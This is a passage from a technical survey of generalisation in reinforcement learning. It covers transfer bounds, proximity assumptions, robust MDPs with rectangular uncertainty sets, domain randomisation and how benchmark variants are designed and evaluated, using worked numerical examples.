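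The guarantee therefore depends on the size of ξ_tr relative to 1/H. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 over 1,000 steps, the lemma needs ξ_tr to be 0.0001 or less. If ξ_tr and ξ_r are both much smaller than 1/H, Malik and colleagues regard generalisation as trivial, because a policy trained in a single variant can be used in all of them.

### When small physical changes count as large ones

Total variation distance ignores how far apart two outcomes are, which makes it a poor measure for many simulated robots. In the earlier example of the pushed cart, masses of 1 and 1.1 kilograms lead to speeds that differ by only about 0.02 metres per second. If the simulator is deterministic, each cart reaches a single next state with certainty. Because these two states differ, the distance between the distributions is 1, the largest possible, and it would also be 1 if the second cart had a mass of 50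 kilograms.

Chapman and colleagues instead use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the probability in one distribution must be moved to turn it into the other. When each distribution has only one possible outcome, this is the distance between the two outcomes, about 0.02 for the carts. They prove that the difference between a policy's expected returns in two variants is at most proportional to the distances between the variants' transition functions and between their rewards.

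The theorem needs further assumptions, because a small displacement can have large consequences. A robot that lands a centimetre further to the left may miss a ledge. The rewards must change smoothly, and the dynamics and the policy must satisfy

γ · L_T · (1 + L_π) < 1

where γ is the discount factor, L_T limits how much one step can magnify a difference between two states or actions, and L_π limits how sharply the policy's actions change from one state to another. This is a demanding condition. With γ = 0.99 and dynamics that neither magnify nor shrink differences (L_T = 1), L_π must be below about 0.01, so the policy may hardly react to the state at all. A pole that is falling over magnifies differences, which makes the condition stricter still. The theorem is best suited to problems with strong discounting, or with dynamics that damp out small errors. Outside these conditions transfer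 may still work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### Weak and Strong Proximity

When ξ_tr is around 1/H or larger, closeness alone guarantees little, so one needs another assumption. An obvious one is that some policy does well in every variant. Malik and colleagues define two versions of this assumption, both of which include the limits ξ_tr and ξ_r.

Weak Proximity requires one deterministic policy whose average return from the starting state is within α of the best possible in every variant. In the river crossing without the test, always taking the detour loses 0.3 when the bridge is dry and nothing when it is icy, so the condition holds with α = 0.3. When α = 0, Weak Proximity includes the principle of unchanged optimality.

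Under Strong Proximity, one policy must be within α of the best possible from every state, including states it would never reach by itself.

Malik and colleagues illustrate Weak Proximity with a robot that must reach any one of the goals its task accepts. The accepted goals differ between tasks, but one goal is accepted in all of them. From the starting state, heading for this shared goal is optimal in every task, so Weak Proximity holds with α = 0. But from a state where the robot has too little time left to reach the shared goal, its best move is towards a nearby goal, and which nearby goals are accepted depends on the task. No single policy is optimal from that state in every task, so Strong Proximity fails for small α.

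### A good policy that is too hard to find

Under Weak Proximity, a policy that works in every variant exists, but Malik and colleagues prove that finding it can take prohibitively many queries. In each query, the learner names a state and an action in some variant and receives the reward and a next state. This makes learning easier than it is for a real agent, which would have to reach a state before trying anything there. The result holds even though drawing new variants doesn't count as a query and every variant is easy to solve by itself.

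In the example behind their Theorem 1, all the variants share one deterministic transition function. The states form a binary tree with H levels, and the agent goes left or right at each. Halfway down, the tree has split into 2^(H/2−1) subtrees. In each variant, every subtree contains one path whose rewards, each of order 1/H, add up to 1. This path leads to a different leaf in each variant, except in one subtree, where it leads to the same leaf in all of them.

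A learner can solve a single variant by picking any subtree, searching it for the first small reward and then following the rewards down. But it will almost certainly have picked an ordinary subtree, where the path it finds earns almost nothing in the other variants. The path to the special leaf earns 1 in every variant, but within any single variant other paths earn 1 too. The numerical descriptions of the states are random, so they don't indicate where the rewards are.

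Theorem 1 concerns any algorithm that has at least an even chance of finding a policy whose average return is within 1/4 of the best. Its cost, according to the theorem, is at least of order

min{|A|^H, 2^d}

where |A| is the number of actions and d is the number of features that describe a state and action. For this particular tree, the formula seems too pessimistic. A learner could find the winning path in one ordinary subtree and then check the same position in all the others, looking for the one that doesn't match. That takes roughly 2^(H/2) queries. This is still exponential, however, and with H = 100 there are more than 500 trillion subtrees to check.

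Corollary 2 covers variants with the same rewards and slightly different transition functions. The tree now takes up only the first half of the episode. Each leaf leads to a corridor of H/2 steps, where the agent has no choices, and reaching the far end is worth 1. In each variant, every step of most corridors has probability 10/H of sending the agent to a worthless state. The other corridors are safe, but only one corridor is safe in every variant. With H = 100, each step of an unsafe corridor fails with probability 0.1, so the agent has a chance of about 0.005 of surviving all 50 steps. The transition functions differ by at most 0.1 at any step, but an agent that chooses an unsafe corridor loses almost the entire expected return.

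In the tree, each action on the way to a safe corridor also has a very small chance of taking the agent straight to the reward, which gives a faint clue to the path. By repeating actions many times, a learner can solve any one variant with a reasonable number of queries. But finding the corridor that is safe in all variants again takes exponentially many queries.

The problem remains even if the algorithm can train further on the test variant. Malik and colleagues prove that, in these examples, an algorithm can solve a new variant substantially faster than from scratch only if it has already made exponentially many queries in training.

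Both examples satisfy the principle of unchanged optimality, and a single policy can be optimal in every variant even without memory. But the principle guarantees only that a suitable policy exists, so a benchmark can be fair in Irpan and Song's sense and still be infeasible to solve in practice.

### When averaging over variants works

For the positive result, Theorem 2, Malik and colleagues assume Strong Proximity and a deterministic transition function that all the variants share. The algorithm builds up a fixed sequence of actions:

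1. Draw n variants. In each one, play the actions chosen so far. Since the transitions are the same and involve no chance, this leads to the same state every time.
2. From that state, try every action in every variant. Add the immediate reward to an estimate of the best return still achievable from the next state. The estimate may be too low by up to β.
3. Average the totals for each action over the n variants, and add the action with the highest average to the sequence.
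4. Repeat until the sequence has H actions.

With n = (H²/ε²) · log(2H|A|/δ), the probability is at least 1 − δ that the average return of this sequence is within

ε + 3αH + 3βH

of the best possible. The number of queries is polynomial in H and |A|, not exponential.

In the hidden tree, the algorithm can fail because Strong Proximity doesn't hold. At the first fork, the best achievable return is 1 on both sides in every variant, because every subtree contains a winning path. The averages are therefore equal and don't favour the special subtree, so the algorithm will probably miss it. By the time the averages differ, the algorithm can no longer reach the special leaf. Under Strong Proximity with α = 0, a tie is harmless, because from any state the algorithm reaches, some continuation is optimal in all the variants.

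A polynomial number of samples can still be large. With ten steps, two actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the algorithm draws about 67,000 variants at each step. If α and β are both 0.01, the guarantee also allows an extra loss of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Small errors add up over the steps here too, and Malik and colleagues show that no algorithm can reduce the loss due to β by more than a logarithmic factor. They leave open whether the same is true of α.

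Theorem 2 requires identical deterministic transition functions, but Theorem 1 has them too and its conclusion is the opposite. Sharing a transition function is therefore not enough, even when the rewards are nearly equal and one policy is optimal from the initial state in every variant. Theorem 2 also assumes that the shared policy does well from every state. Under this assumption, the rewards may differ by any amount, since ξ_r doesn't appear in the guarantee. Neither theorem covers the case where Strong Proximity holds and the transition functions differ by around 1/H.

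Malik and colleagues conclude that total variation distance is the wrong way to measure similarity between variants. This is convincing if the measure is meant to guarantee efficient learning. But Theorem 1 and Corollary 2 show that some families of variants are intractable, not that typical ones are. The hidden trees are difficult because a state gives no information about what lies beyond it, whereas a robot that learns to step over one stone has usually learned something about stepping over the next. The positive result is equally far from practice. Malik and colleagues describe its setting as a toy one and acknowledge that requiring deterministic variants with identical sets of states is very restrictive. The result could apply to driving in different countries, for example, if one could already translate each country's road signs into a common meaning.

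### Predicting the loss from the distance between contexts

Instead of proving a bound, one can try to predict how much return a policy will lose in a new variant. Cho, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the loss grows in a straight line with the distance between contexts. If π_x is a policy trained in context x, its predicted loss in context x′ is

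J(π_x,x) − J(π_x,x′) = θ · |x − x′|

where x is a single number, such as a pendulum's length, and θ is a constant slope. The simulation lemma gives some support for this shape. If the transition probabilities change at a steady rate as x changes, the lemma's upper limit on the loss also grows in a straight line. But the actual loss may be anywhere below that limit.

Cho and colleagues use the prediction to decide which variants to train on. Their method trains one policy at a time, each in a single variant. From the results so far, it estimates how well training would go in each remaining variant, allowing for some uncertainty. It then subtracts the predicted loss at every distance and picks the variant with the largest expected improvement over the whole range. At the end, it assigns each variant the policy that scored highest there. This favours the method more than testing a single policy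 would, because the policies are chosen using scores from the same variants on which the method is judged.

The method was tested on 12 families of simulated control tasks and 10 of traffic tasks. Each family had between 40 and 100 variants, and the multi-policy methods trained 15 policies. The table gives average scores, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

| Training method | Control tasks | Traffic tasks |
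|---|---|---|
| A separate policy for every variant | 0.809 | 0.678 |
| One policy for all variants, with the context as input | 0.696 | 0.606 |
| 15 policies, variants chosen at random | 0.890 | 0.759 |
| 15 policies, variants chosen from the straight-line prediction alone | 0.890 | 0.747 |
| 15 policies, variants chosen by the full method | 0.900 | 0.767 |
| 15 policies, variants chosen with all results known in advance | 0.930 | 0.785 |

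Most of the improvement comes from having several policies to choose from, since even choosing the variants at random gives much better results than either conventional approach. The full method scores about 0.01 higher than random choice. The version that uses only the straight-line prediction and assumes that training goes equally well on every variant does no better than random choice. With 15 policies spread over at most 100 variants, any reasonable choice may cover the range well enough, so these scores are weak evidence for or against the prediction.

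Cho and colleagues also tested the assumption by calculating the correlation between predicted and observed losses. It was between 0.3 and 0.5 for many tasks, above 0.6 for energy-saving driving, and close to 0 for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Cho and colleagues consider a straight line reasonable in most cases. That seems generous, since a correlation of 0.5 means that the line accounts for only a quarter of the variation. The full method still scored well on HalfCheetah, but not because it predicted the loss accurately.

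The straight line is likely to fit poorly. Returns have a lower limit, so a policy that has already failed can't lose much more. On the walkway, a policy loses 0.63 of the return when the risk at each plank is 1 per cent, 0.87 when it is 2 per cent, and 0.99 when it is 5 per cent. The loss rises steeply and then levels off, although the transition probabilities change at a steady rate. Some variants are also easier than the training environment, so a policy may do better in them. Cho and colleagues measure the gap as an absolute difference, which counts an improvement as a gap, but the straight line predicts only losses.

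The choice of scale also matters. For the pushed cart, increasing the mass from 0.5 to 1 kilogram reduces the added speed by 0.2 metres per second, but the same increase from 1.5 to 2 kilograms reduces it by only 0.03. Measuring the context as 1 divided by the mass would remove this discrepancy, but choosing that scale requires knowing the physics. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles only one varying quantity and relies on an explicit measure of similarity. Procgen's level seeds provide no such measure.

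## Good performance under the worst transition function

A researcher can specify which transition functions the agent might face and judge each policy by its worst performance across them, instead of assuming that a new transition function will be close to the old one. This approach arose because planners usually have to estimate transition probabilities from past observations. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, point out that these estimates are often far from accurate and that the optimal policy can be very sensitive to them. Iyengar (2002) started from the same problem in *Robust dynamic programming*, and all three researchers looked for policies that still do well if the estimates are wrong.

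### Choosing a policy by its lowest return

Their model, the robust MDP, replaces the single transition function of an ordinary MDP with a set U of transition functions, the uncertainty set. Write J(π,T) for the average return of policy π when the transition function is T. The aim is to find the policy that achieves

max_π min_{T∈U} J(π,T)

The minimum over transition functions is taken after the policy is chosen, so different policies can have different worst cases. For example, a robot that runs may do worst on ice, while one that shuffles may do worst on gravel. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes this as a game in which the agent first commits to a policy and an adversary then picks the transition function. The adversary is only a way of describing the minimum, and the definition doesn't assume that the environment is actually hostile.

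On this definition, a policy generalises well if its lowest return over U is high. How often each transition function occurs makes no difference.

### Domain randomisation and the average

Robotics researchers more often use domain randomisation. The simulator draws quantities such as mass and friction at random during training, and the agent learns to maximise its average return over these draws. Maximising average return can lead to a different policy from maximising worst-case return. Suppose the bridge in the river crossing is icy on 20 per cent of days and the agent can't see the surface.

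| Policy | Return when dry | Return when icy | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the bridge | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| Always take the detour | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Test, then bridge if dry and detour if icy | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.55 |

Of the two policies that need no memory, the bridge generalises better when judged by average performance, and the detour generalises better when judged by the worst case. The ranking changes even though the policies and the river stay the same. Testing the surface has the highest average performance, but the test reduces its return, so it does worse than the detour in the worst case.

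The detour is better in the worst case even if the bridge freezes only once in a century. This seems absurd if one knows that ice is so rare. A designer can account for the risk that a fall destroys the robot without using the worst case, by giving falls a large negative reward, which also lowers the average.

A better reason to use the worst case is that one may have no idea how often ice occurs. An average can't be lower than its lowest term, so the lowest average over all possible frequencies of ice is the return in the worst variant. Partial knowledge of the frequency leads to a criterion between the average and the worst case. If ice occurs on 10 to 30 per cent of days, crossing the bridge earns an average return of at least 0.69, and the agent should prefer it to the detour.

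### The robust Bellman equation and rectangularity

In an ordinary MDP, one can find an optimal policy by calculating V(s), the best average return from each state s. The Bellman equation expresses V(s) in terms of the values of the states that may come next. Its robust version adds a minimum:

V(s) = max_a min_{p∈U(s,a)} Σ p(s′) · [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

Here U(s,a) is the set of possible probability distributions over the next state after action a in state s, and the sum runs over all next states s′. The agent picks the action that does best under that action's least favourable distribution. At the river, the bridge is worth 0.2 and the detour 0.6, so V(start) = 0.6 if the agent can't test. In larger problems, one starts with a guess for every V(s) and applies the equation repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

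The equation uses the worst distribution for each state and action separately. This is correct if U is rectangular, which means that it contains every combination of one distribution from each U(s,a). The name comes from geometry, since a rectangle contains every combination of a horizontal position from one interval and a vertical position from another.

Under rectangularity, the adversary's choice in one state never restricts its choice in another, so one can solve many small problems instead of a single large one. Grand-Clément shows that without rectangularity, even calculating the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time.

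A weaker version, s-rectangularity, lets the adversary choose separately for each state but requires one joint choice for all the actions there. The best policy may then be randomised. Suppose an agent must cross one of two bridges and the wind always hits exactly one of them. The bridge hit by the wind holds with probability 0.7, and the other always holds. An agent that picks a bridge by tossing a fair coin gets across with probability 0.85, whichever bridge the wind hits. If the adversary can choose separately for each action, it can make the wind hit both bridges, and the agent then gets across with probability 0.7 however it picks.

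Grand-Clément also proves that one can't weaken the assumption much further. A Bellman equation of this kind gives the right answer for all rewards, starting states and discount factors only if the set of all mixtures of the uncertainty set's members is s-rectangular.

### Worst cases that cannot occur together

The combinations that make the problem solvable may be impossible in reality. Suppose the agent now has to cross both bridges, one after the other, and the wind keeps the same direction all day. A west wind exposes the first bridge and an east wind exposes the second. Either way, the agent gets across both with probability 0.7, which is better than the detour's 0.6. But a rectangular set also contains a transition function in which both bridges are exposed, and the probability is then 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The policy computed with the robust Bellman equation therefore takes the detour,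 even though the two bridges can't both be exposed on the same day.

Iyengar, who took the idea of rectangularity from economics, warns that it is not always appropriate. Rectangularity also lets the adversary choose again each time the agent returns to a state. Iyengar considers this reasonable for a road network, where traffic may have changed by the time a driver returns to a junction, but perhaps not for a data network, where messages return much faster than conditions change.

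Iyengar proves that a policy that always treats the same state in the same way has the same worst-case return whether the adversary must keep to one choice or may change it. For an agent with memory, the worst-case return can be much lower if the adversary may change its choice. For example, the testing policy's worst-case return falls from 0.55 to 0.15 if the adversary can ice the bridge over just after the agent has tested it.

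One of Grand-Clément's examples shows how much memory can help against a fixed adversary. An agent keeps returning to a fork where one path leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, and the adversary decides at the start which path is which. Without memory, the agent can do no better than choose at random each time, for a worst-case return of 2.37 when γ = 0.9. An agent that chooses at random once, remembers what happened, and takes the good path from then on gets 4.29.

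The advantage disappears if the set also contains a transition function under which each path leads to reward half the time, because the agent then has nothing to learn. The adaptation researchers want from agents with memory can therefore look worthless under rectangular models.

### Adversarial training

When U is rectangular and the policy is fixed, finding the worst transition function is itself an MDP. The adversary's actions are the transition probabilities it may choose, and its reward is the negative of the agent's. Simulated robots have far too many states to solve this MDP exactly, but a second learning algorithm can approximate the solution by playing the adversary. In adversarial training, the two take turns learning. The adversary learns to reduce the agent's return, for example by changing the friction or pushing the robot, and the agent learns to do well despite this. The limits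 on the adversary, such as a maximum force, determine the uncertainty set.

Any transition function the adversary finds gives a return at least as high as the true minimum, so a weak adversary makes the agent look more robust than it is. Random search has the same problem. If the agent fails in 1 per cent of variants, a test on 15 randomly chosen variants will miss all the failures with probability 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86.

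The two learners may also fail to converge. In the river example, the agent will learn to take the detour if the adversary can freeze the bridge. Ice then no longer affects the agent's return, so the adversary gains nothing by keeping the bridge frozen. If it lets the ice melt, the agent can learn to use the bridge again, and the cycle repeats.

A simpler method draws variants at random but trains only on the fraction where the agent currently does worst. Training on all of them is ordinary domain randomisation, and reducing the fraction brings the objective closer to worst-case performance.

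### What robustness costs and what wider training gains

Iyengar's early experiments tested robust policies on randomly generated problems where the agent decides at each step whether to stop and collect a reward or carry on. Iyengar estimated the transition probabilities from a simulated history, built an uncertainty set around the estimates, and compared the robust policy with the policy that was optimal for the estimates. With sets at the 95 per cent confidence level, the robust policy earned about 15 per cent less than the other policy if the estimates were correct, but more than two and a half times as much in the worst case. According to Iyengar, the two policies may have differed in only a few critical states.

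Each policy was certain to win by the standard for which it was optimal, so only the sizes of the two differences are informative. They suggest that a policy can be made robust with quite little loss of performance. However, the experiments did not compare the policies under the probabilities that generated the history, which is the comparison that would matter most to someone using the policy.

Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) provide more recent evidence on average-case training in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*. They trained three algorithms on 18 simulated control tasks, either with fixed dynamics or with one of four levels of domain randomisation. At each level, they multiplied the body's mass, joint damping, motor strength, friction and limb length by random factors. They then tested the policies on two fixed sets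 of 15 variants, one close to the default dynamics and one further from them. The ranges for mass were as follows.

| Setting | Mass, as a multiple of the default |
|---|---|
| Narrow training | 0.85 to 1.15 |
| Moderate training | 0.80 to 1.20 |
| Broad training | 0.70 to 1.30 |
| Extensive training | 0.50 to 1.80 |
| Nearby test variants | 0.85 to 1.15 |
| Shifted test variants | 0.70 to 0.85, or 1.15 to 1.30 |

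Narrow randomisation often improved the results on the nearby variants, but widening the range further could undo some of the gain. Surprisingly, the broad and extensive ranges, which include all of the shifted variants, did not consistently lead to better results on them than the narrow and moderate ranges. In a task where a robotic finger spins an object, training on the narrow range did well on the shifted variants even though they all lay outside that range. None of the three algorithms consistently benefited more than the others.

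Hamed and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. A wider range exposes the agent to more kinds of dynamics, but it makes the task harder and leaves less experience of each kind. The policies may also have had to compromise between variants that require different actions. The published comparisons use the best training run for each setting, so they may overstate typical performance.

Hamed and colleagues' results show that including the test variants in the training range is not enough to ensure good performance on them. Hamed and colleagues did not train any agent for the worst case, so their results don't show whether such an agent would have done better on the shifted variants. Adversarial training might have a similar problem when the uncertainty set is large, because the agent has to learn under harder conditions, but testing this would need a separate experiment.

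### Who chooses the uncertainty set?

The main objection to worst-case evaluation is that the result depends on which transition functions the researcher includes in U. Suppose that U contains every bridge that holds with a probability between x and 0.9. The worst-case return of taking the bridge is then x, which is higher than that of the detour when x is 0.61 but lower when x is 0.59. Adding transition functions to U can lower a policy's score but never raise it. If U includes a flood that makes both routes impassable, every policy scores 0, so the scores can't be used to compare policies.

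Average-case evaluation has a version of this problem and requires more information, because someone has to choose a probability for each variant as well as list the variants. However, a single unlikely variant can determine the worst case, but it has little effect on an average.

One reply is to estimate the set from data. Iyengar counts how often each next state followed each action and includes every distribution close enough to the observed frequencies, with the cutoff depending on the number of observations and the desired level of confidence. If a bridge has held in 9 out of 10 crossings, the 95 per cent set for its probability of holding goes down to about 0.67. If it has held in 90 out of 100, the set goes down only to about 0.84. If the set contains the true transition function, the agent's actual average return can't be lower than the worst-case return over the set.

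This guarantee requires every set to contain the true distribution for its state-action pair. If 100 pairs each have an independent 95 per cent confidence set, the probability that all the sets contain the true distributions is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. A joint guarantee of 95 per cent needs much wider sets, and rectangularity then lets the adversary pick the worst distribution from every set at once.

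A more serious limitation for generalisation is that the data come from past conditions. If all 100 crossings took place on dry days, the set excludes the icy bridge, and more dry crossings only make the set smaller. Such sets protect against having too few observations of a familiar environment, but not against unfamiliar environments.

Another reply is to base the set of transition functions on engineering tolerances. If a manufacturer guarantees that a robot's mass is within 5 per cent of its specification and its motors within 10 per cent, the set has a justification that doesn't depend on the experiment. The worst-case score then measures how badly a robot that passes inspection could perform. Worst-case evaluation is probably easiest to justify here, because the manufacturer wants every robot to work and can reject those outside the limits.

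However, tolerances cover only the robot, not the floors it will walk on. They are also usually specified separately for each part, which can make the worst case too pessimistic, as rectangularity does. If five independent properties each have a 10 per cent chance of being near their least favourable limit, all five are near it in only one robot in 100,000. A manufacturer may reasonably prefer to replace that robot rather than make all the others walk more cautiously.

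## Choosing the variants an agent is tested on

The builders of an ordinary benchmark have to choose its variants, just as someone has to choose what goes into an uncertainty set, and they may do so without thinking about transition functions. For example, someone who writes a program to generate new mazes has in effect decided that the agent's movements will work the same way in all of them.

### What existing environments vary

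Kirk and colleagues sorted their 55 environments by what can differ between variants. Many environments count towards more than one row.

| What can vary | Number of environments |
|---|---|
| Starting states | 42 |
| Observations | 29 |
| Rewards | 20 |
| Transition function | 19 |

The survey first appeared in 2021 and in a journal in 2023, so its counts describe the benchmarks of that period. Kirk and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that rearranging objects, or changing how a simulator draws them, is easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics. According to their table, about half of the environments that can vary the transition function can also vary the rewards. In those environments, a researcher who wants to test new dynamics alone has to hold the rewards fixed.

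RWRL, a set of simulated control tasks, is the only environment that varies the transition function alone, though it was not intended as a test of zero-shot transfer. In a digitised copy of the survey's table, the row for RWRL seems to list rewards and starting states as well, but this is probably a copying error. As copied, the table has 45 environments with varying starting states and 23 with varying rewards, more than the survey's text reports. If RWRL varies only its dynamics, and the Distracting Control Suite varies only its observations, as the survey's description of the suite suggests, the totals fall to 43 and 21. The remaining difference of one may be an omission in the text, whose separate categories add up to 54 environments.

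Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, examined a more recent collection of 2,183 papers and over 200 environments. Their seven categories include the number of agents and the kind of reward, but not what changes between training and testing, so the study does not update these counts. They also document a shift towards environments made of language and software, where the transition function describes how a web page or an external tool responds to the agent.

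Luo and colleagues define an environment by its states, actions and transition function, and a task by its rewards, starting states and time limits. A new starting position is therefore a new task in the same environment, while a new coefficient of friction makes a new environment. But they also give new visual textures as an example of a changed environment, although their definition doesn't mention what the agent observes. "A new environment" can therefore mean a change in the transition function or only in appearance.

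### Seed-generated and controllable variants

In a seed-generated environment, the researcher chooses only a random seed, and a program turns it into a level. In a controllable environment, the researcher sets properties such as friction or the number of enemies directly. Of the 55 environments in the survey, 21 use seeds, sometimes alongside direct controls.

Procgen is the best-known seed-generated benchmark. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) describes its 16 games, in which the seed determines the layout, the artwork, and where and when characters appear. The usual experiment uses the easy setting, where agents train on 200 levels for 25 million steps. In the hard setting, they train on 500 levels, usually for 200 million steps. Both settings draw test levels from the full distribution.

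*DRED* (2024) follows the easy protocol but removes the training levels from the test set. This makes almost no difference in Procgen, because the supply of levels is practically endless, but it would matter in a small family of levels. If the training levels made up a fifth of all equally likely levels, a test on the full range would show only four fifths of the gap between training levels and new ones.

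Cobbe and colleagues designed the Procgen games to need as little memory as possible, which assumes that the current picture shows nearly everything that matters. They also made every game deterministic once the seed is fixed. In Chaser, the enemies make pseudorandom decisions that depend on the level's seed, so two levels could look identical at some moment and the same action could still lead to different next states. Strictly speaking, this is a hidden difference in the transition function, and Kirk and colleagues' classification of Procgen leaves it out. One can also treat the enemies' decisions as random, in which case the agent only has to play well against unpredictable enemies.

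Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on 100 to 100,000 levels. The agents overfitted to small training sets in almost every game, and some needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the generalisation gap. Other agents trained on levels in a fixed order and moved on only after completing the current level. They became competent at the first several levels but did very badly when the levels came in a random order.

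Such tests can show that an agent has overfitted without showing what it has overfitted to. Suppose the training seeds at the river produce brown, dry bridges and the test seeds produce white, icy ones, and the agents can see the colour but not the ice. Agent A always takes the bridge. Agent B takes brown bridges, but because white ones are unfamiliar, it tests the surface eight times and then takes the detour whatever it finds.

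| Bridge | Return of agent A | Return of agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and dry (training) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| White and icy (test) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| White and dry | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Brown and icy | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Both agents fall from 0.90 to 0.20, but A fails because the dynamics changed and B because the appearance changed. Testing them on a white, dry bridge would distinguish the two causes. A researcher who controls only the seed can't request such a level and would have to search the generated levels for one. If the generator always makes icy bridges white and dry ones brown, it never produces such a level.

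Controllable variants cover only the differences that the designer thought of. But a generator can produce combinations nobody planned, and a random sample of its levels gives a fair estimate of the average return over everything it can produce. Kirk and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches, as in MiniHack, where researchers can specify parts of a level and let a generator fill in the rest. This seems sensible, since researchers can measure overall performance and then look for the causes of failure.

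### Interpolation, extrapolation and new combinations

When variants are controllable, one can say where a test variant lies relative to the training variants. Interpolation means testing on values within the training range, and extrapolation means testing on values outside it. A test can also combine values that the agent has encountered only separately. Witty and colleagues instead use "interpolation" and "extrapolation" to distinguish states that the agent could reach from states that it could not.

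In Kirk and colleagues' example, friction ranges from 0.5 to 1 in some training variants, with gravity fixed at 1, and gravity ranges from 0.5 to 1 in the others, with friction fixed at 1. A test with friction at 0.5 and gravity at 1 is interpolation, one with both at 0.5 uses a new combination, and one with friction at 0.2 is extrapolation.

Kirk and colleagues also describe new combinations as lying within the convex hull of the training variants, which is the smallest region without dents that contains them all. But their example includes a new combination outside the hull, the variant with friction and gravity both at 0.5. On a graph of friction against gravity, the training variants form an L-shape. Its convex hull is a triangle in which the two values always add up to at least 1.5, while this variant's values add up to 1.

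The discrepancy matters because familiar values can combine to produce unfamiliar dynamics. A box sliding across a level floor slows down at a rate proportional to friction times gravity. In the training variants, this product is always between 0.5 and 1. With both values at 0.5, it is 0.25, so the box slows down half as quickly as in the most slippery training variant. With friction at 1.25 and gravity at 0.6, friction is outside its training range, but the product is 0.75, which is within the range seen in training. For a robot that only has to push boxes, the "new combination" could well be harder than the "extrapolation".

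Interpolation also requires values with a meaningful order, which surfaces such as ice, gravel and tarmac lack, as do level seeds. Kirk and colleagues expect agents to find interpolation along an ordered factor easiest, and a completely new value of an unordered factor, such as a new kind of surface, hardest.

### Tests with new physical parameters

In an early systematic test of interpolation and extrapolation, Packer and colleagues made three versions of each of six simulated control tasks. In the default version, the physical parameters are fixed. In the random version, the simulator draws each one from an interval around its default at the start of every episode. In the extreme version, it draws them from intervals on either side of that one. A pendulum's length, for example, is 1 by default, between 0.75 and 1.25 in the random version, and either 0.5 to 0.75 or 1.25 to 1.5 in the extreme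 version. Because all the parameters in the extreme version are outside the random version's intervals, it's unclear which one caused a failure there.

They measured how often the agent achieved a goal, such as walking 20 metres, because a heavier robot may earn a different reward for the same walk. The "default" score is the success rate of agents that trained and were tested on the default version, and the "interpolation" score is the equivalent for the random version. The "extrapolation" score is the geometric mean of three success rates:

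- training on the default version and testing on the random version
- training on the default version and testing on the extreme version
- training on the random version and testing on the extreme version

Two of the three therefore measure how well an agent performs after training on a single variant. A geometric mean also penalises uneven results. Success rates of 80, 50 and 20 per cent have a geometric mean of 43 per cent and an ordinary average of 50 per cent.

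The table shows average success rates in per cent. A2C and PPO are standard algorithms, used here without memory. EPOpt concentrates training on the episodes with the lowest returns, and RL² trains an agent with memory to adapt to the current variant.

| Training method | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| PPO | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2.5 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
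| EPOpt with PPO | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |
| RL² with A2C | 45.8 | 46.3 | 33.5 |
| RL² with PPO | 22.2 | 29.9 | 21.4 |

Packer and colleagues concluded that the standard algorithms generalised better than the specialised ones. This is a little too broad, since EPOpt with PPO beat plain PPO on all three scores, although it did worse than plain PPO on three of the six tasks. RL² had an advantage in the tests because it could remember a previous episode in the same variant, which zero-shot transfer does not allow. It still did badly, but it often failed to learn even the default version, so its scores are better evidence that it was hard to train than that memory is useless.

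Scores also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On CartPole, A2C scored 100 for interpolation and 93.6 for extrapolation, whereas PPO scored 39.7 and 10.4 on Hopper, a one-legged robot. The size of the drop is partly due to the benchmark's design, because Packer and colleagues chose the intervals by hand so that agents trained on the default version would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one.

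Benjamins and colleagues later tested new combinations as well. They varied CartPole's pole length and the time between the agent's actions, and compared a broad training set with two narrower ones. Agents did fairly well within the broad training range and in some areas beyond it. But they weren't reliable on new combinations, let alone outside the training range, whether or not they received information about the context. The more recent experiments by Röder and colleagues and by Hamed and colleagues also give little reason to expect reliable extrapolation.

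*OneWorld* (2026) uses a stricter test of interpolation, in which both physical factors of a test world take intermediate values that never occur in training. It tests world models, which predict how an environment will respond. One measure is the error in the physical parameters implied by the predictions. Such a test can show whether a model has learned the dynamics without requiring a policy that uses them well.

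### Certificates for tasks with the same dynamics

Most evaluations only count how often an agent succeeds. In *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026) also want to identify the steps where an agent goes wrong. In their tasks, an agent must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Each new task moves the starting position, the goal or both by a fixed amount. The obstacles stay in place, and an agent that hits one is stuck there for good. All the tasks share one deterministic transition function.

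Their method uses a certificate, a function C(s,i) that gives each state s in task i a number measuring progress. Along successful demonstrations, it must satisfy four conditions:

1. It is never negative in a safe state.
2. It falls by at least some fixed amount at every step until the agent reaches the goal.
3. It is lower at the start of each task than at the end of the previous one.
4. It is negative in every unsafe state.

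If the value starts at 10 and falls by at least 0.5 per step, it can stay non-negative for at most 20 steps, so the agent must reach the goal by then. It cannot have hit an obstacle on the way, because the value is negative at obstacles.

Subramanian and colleagues train a neural network to approximate such a function, using demonstrations from a planner. They run each agent on unseen tasks and calculate the percentage of steps that violate a condition. In the car environments, the agents train on the first five tasks in a sequence and are tested on the next 15, so they must extrapolate to new positions. With two simulated robot arms, the agents train on four tasks and are tested on six new ones.

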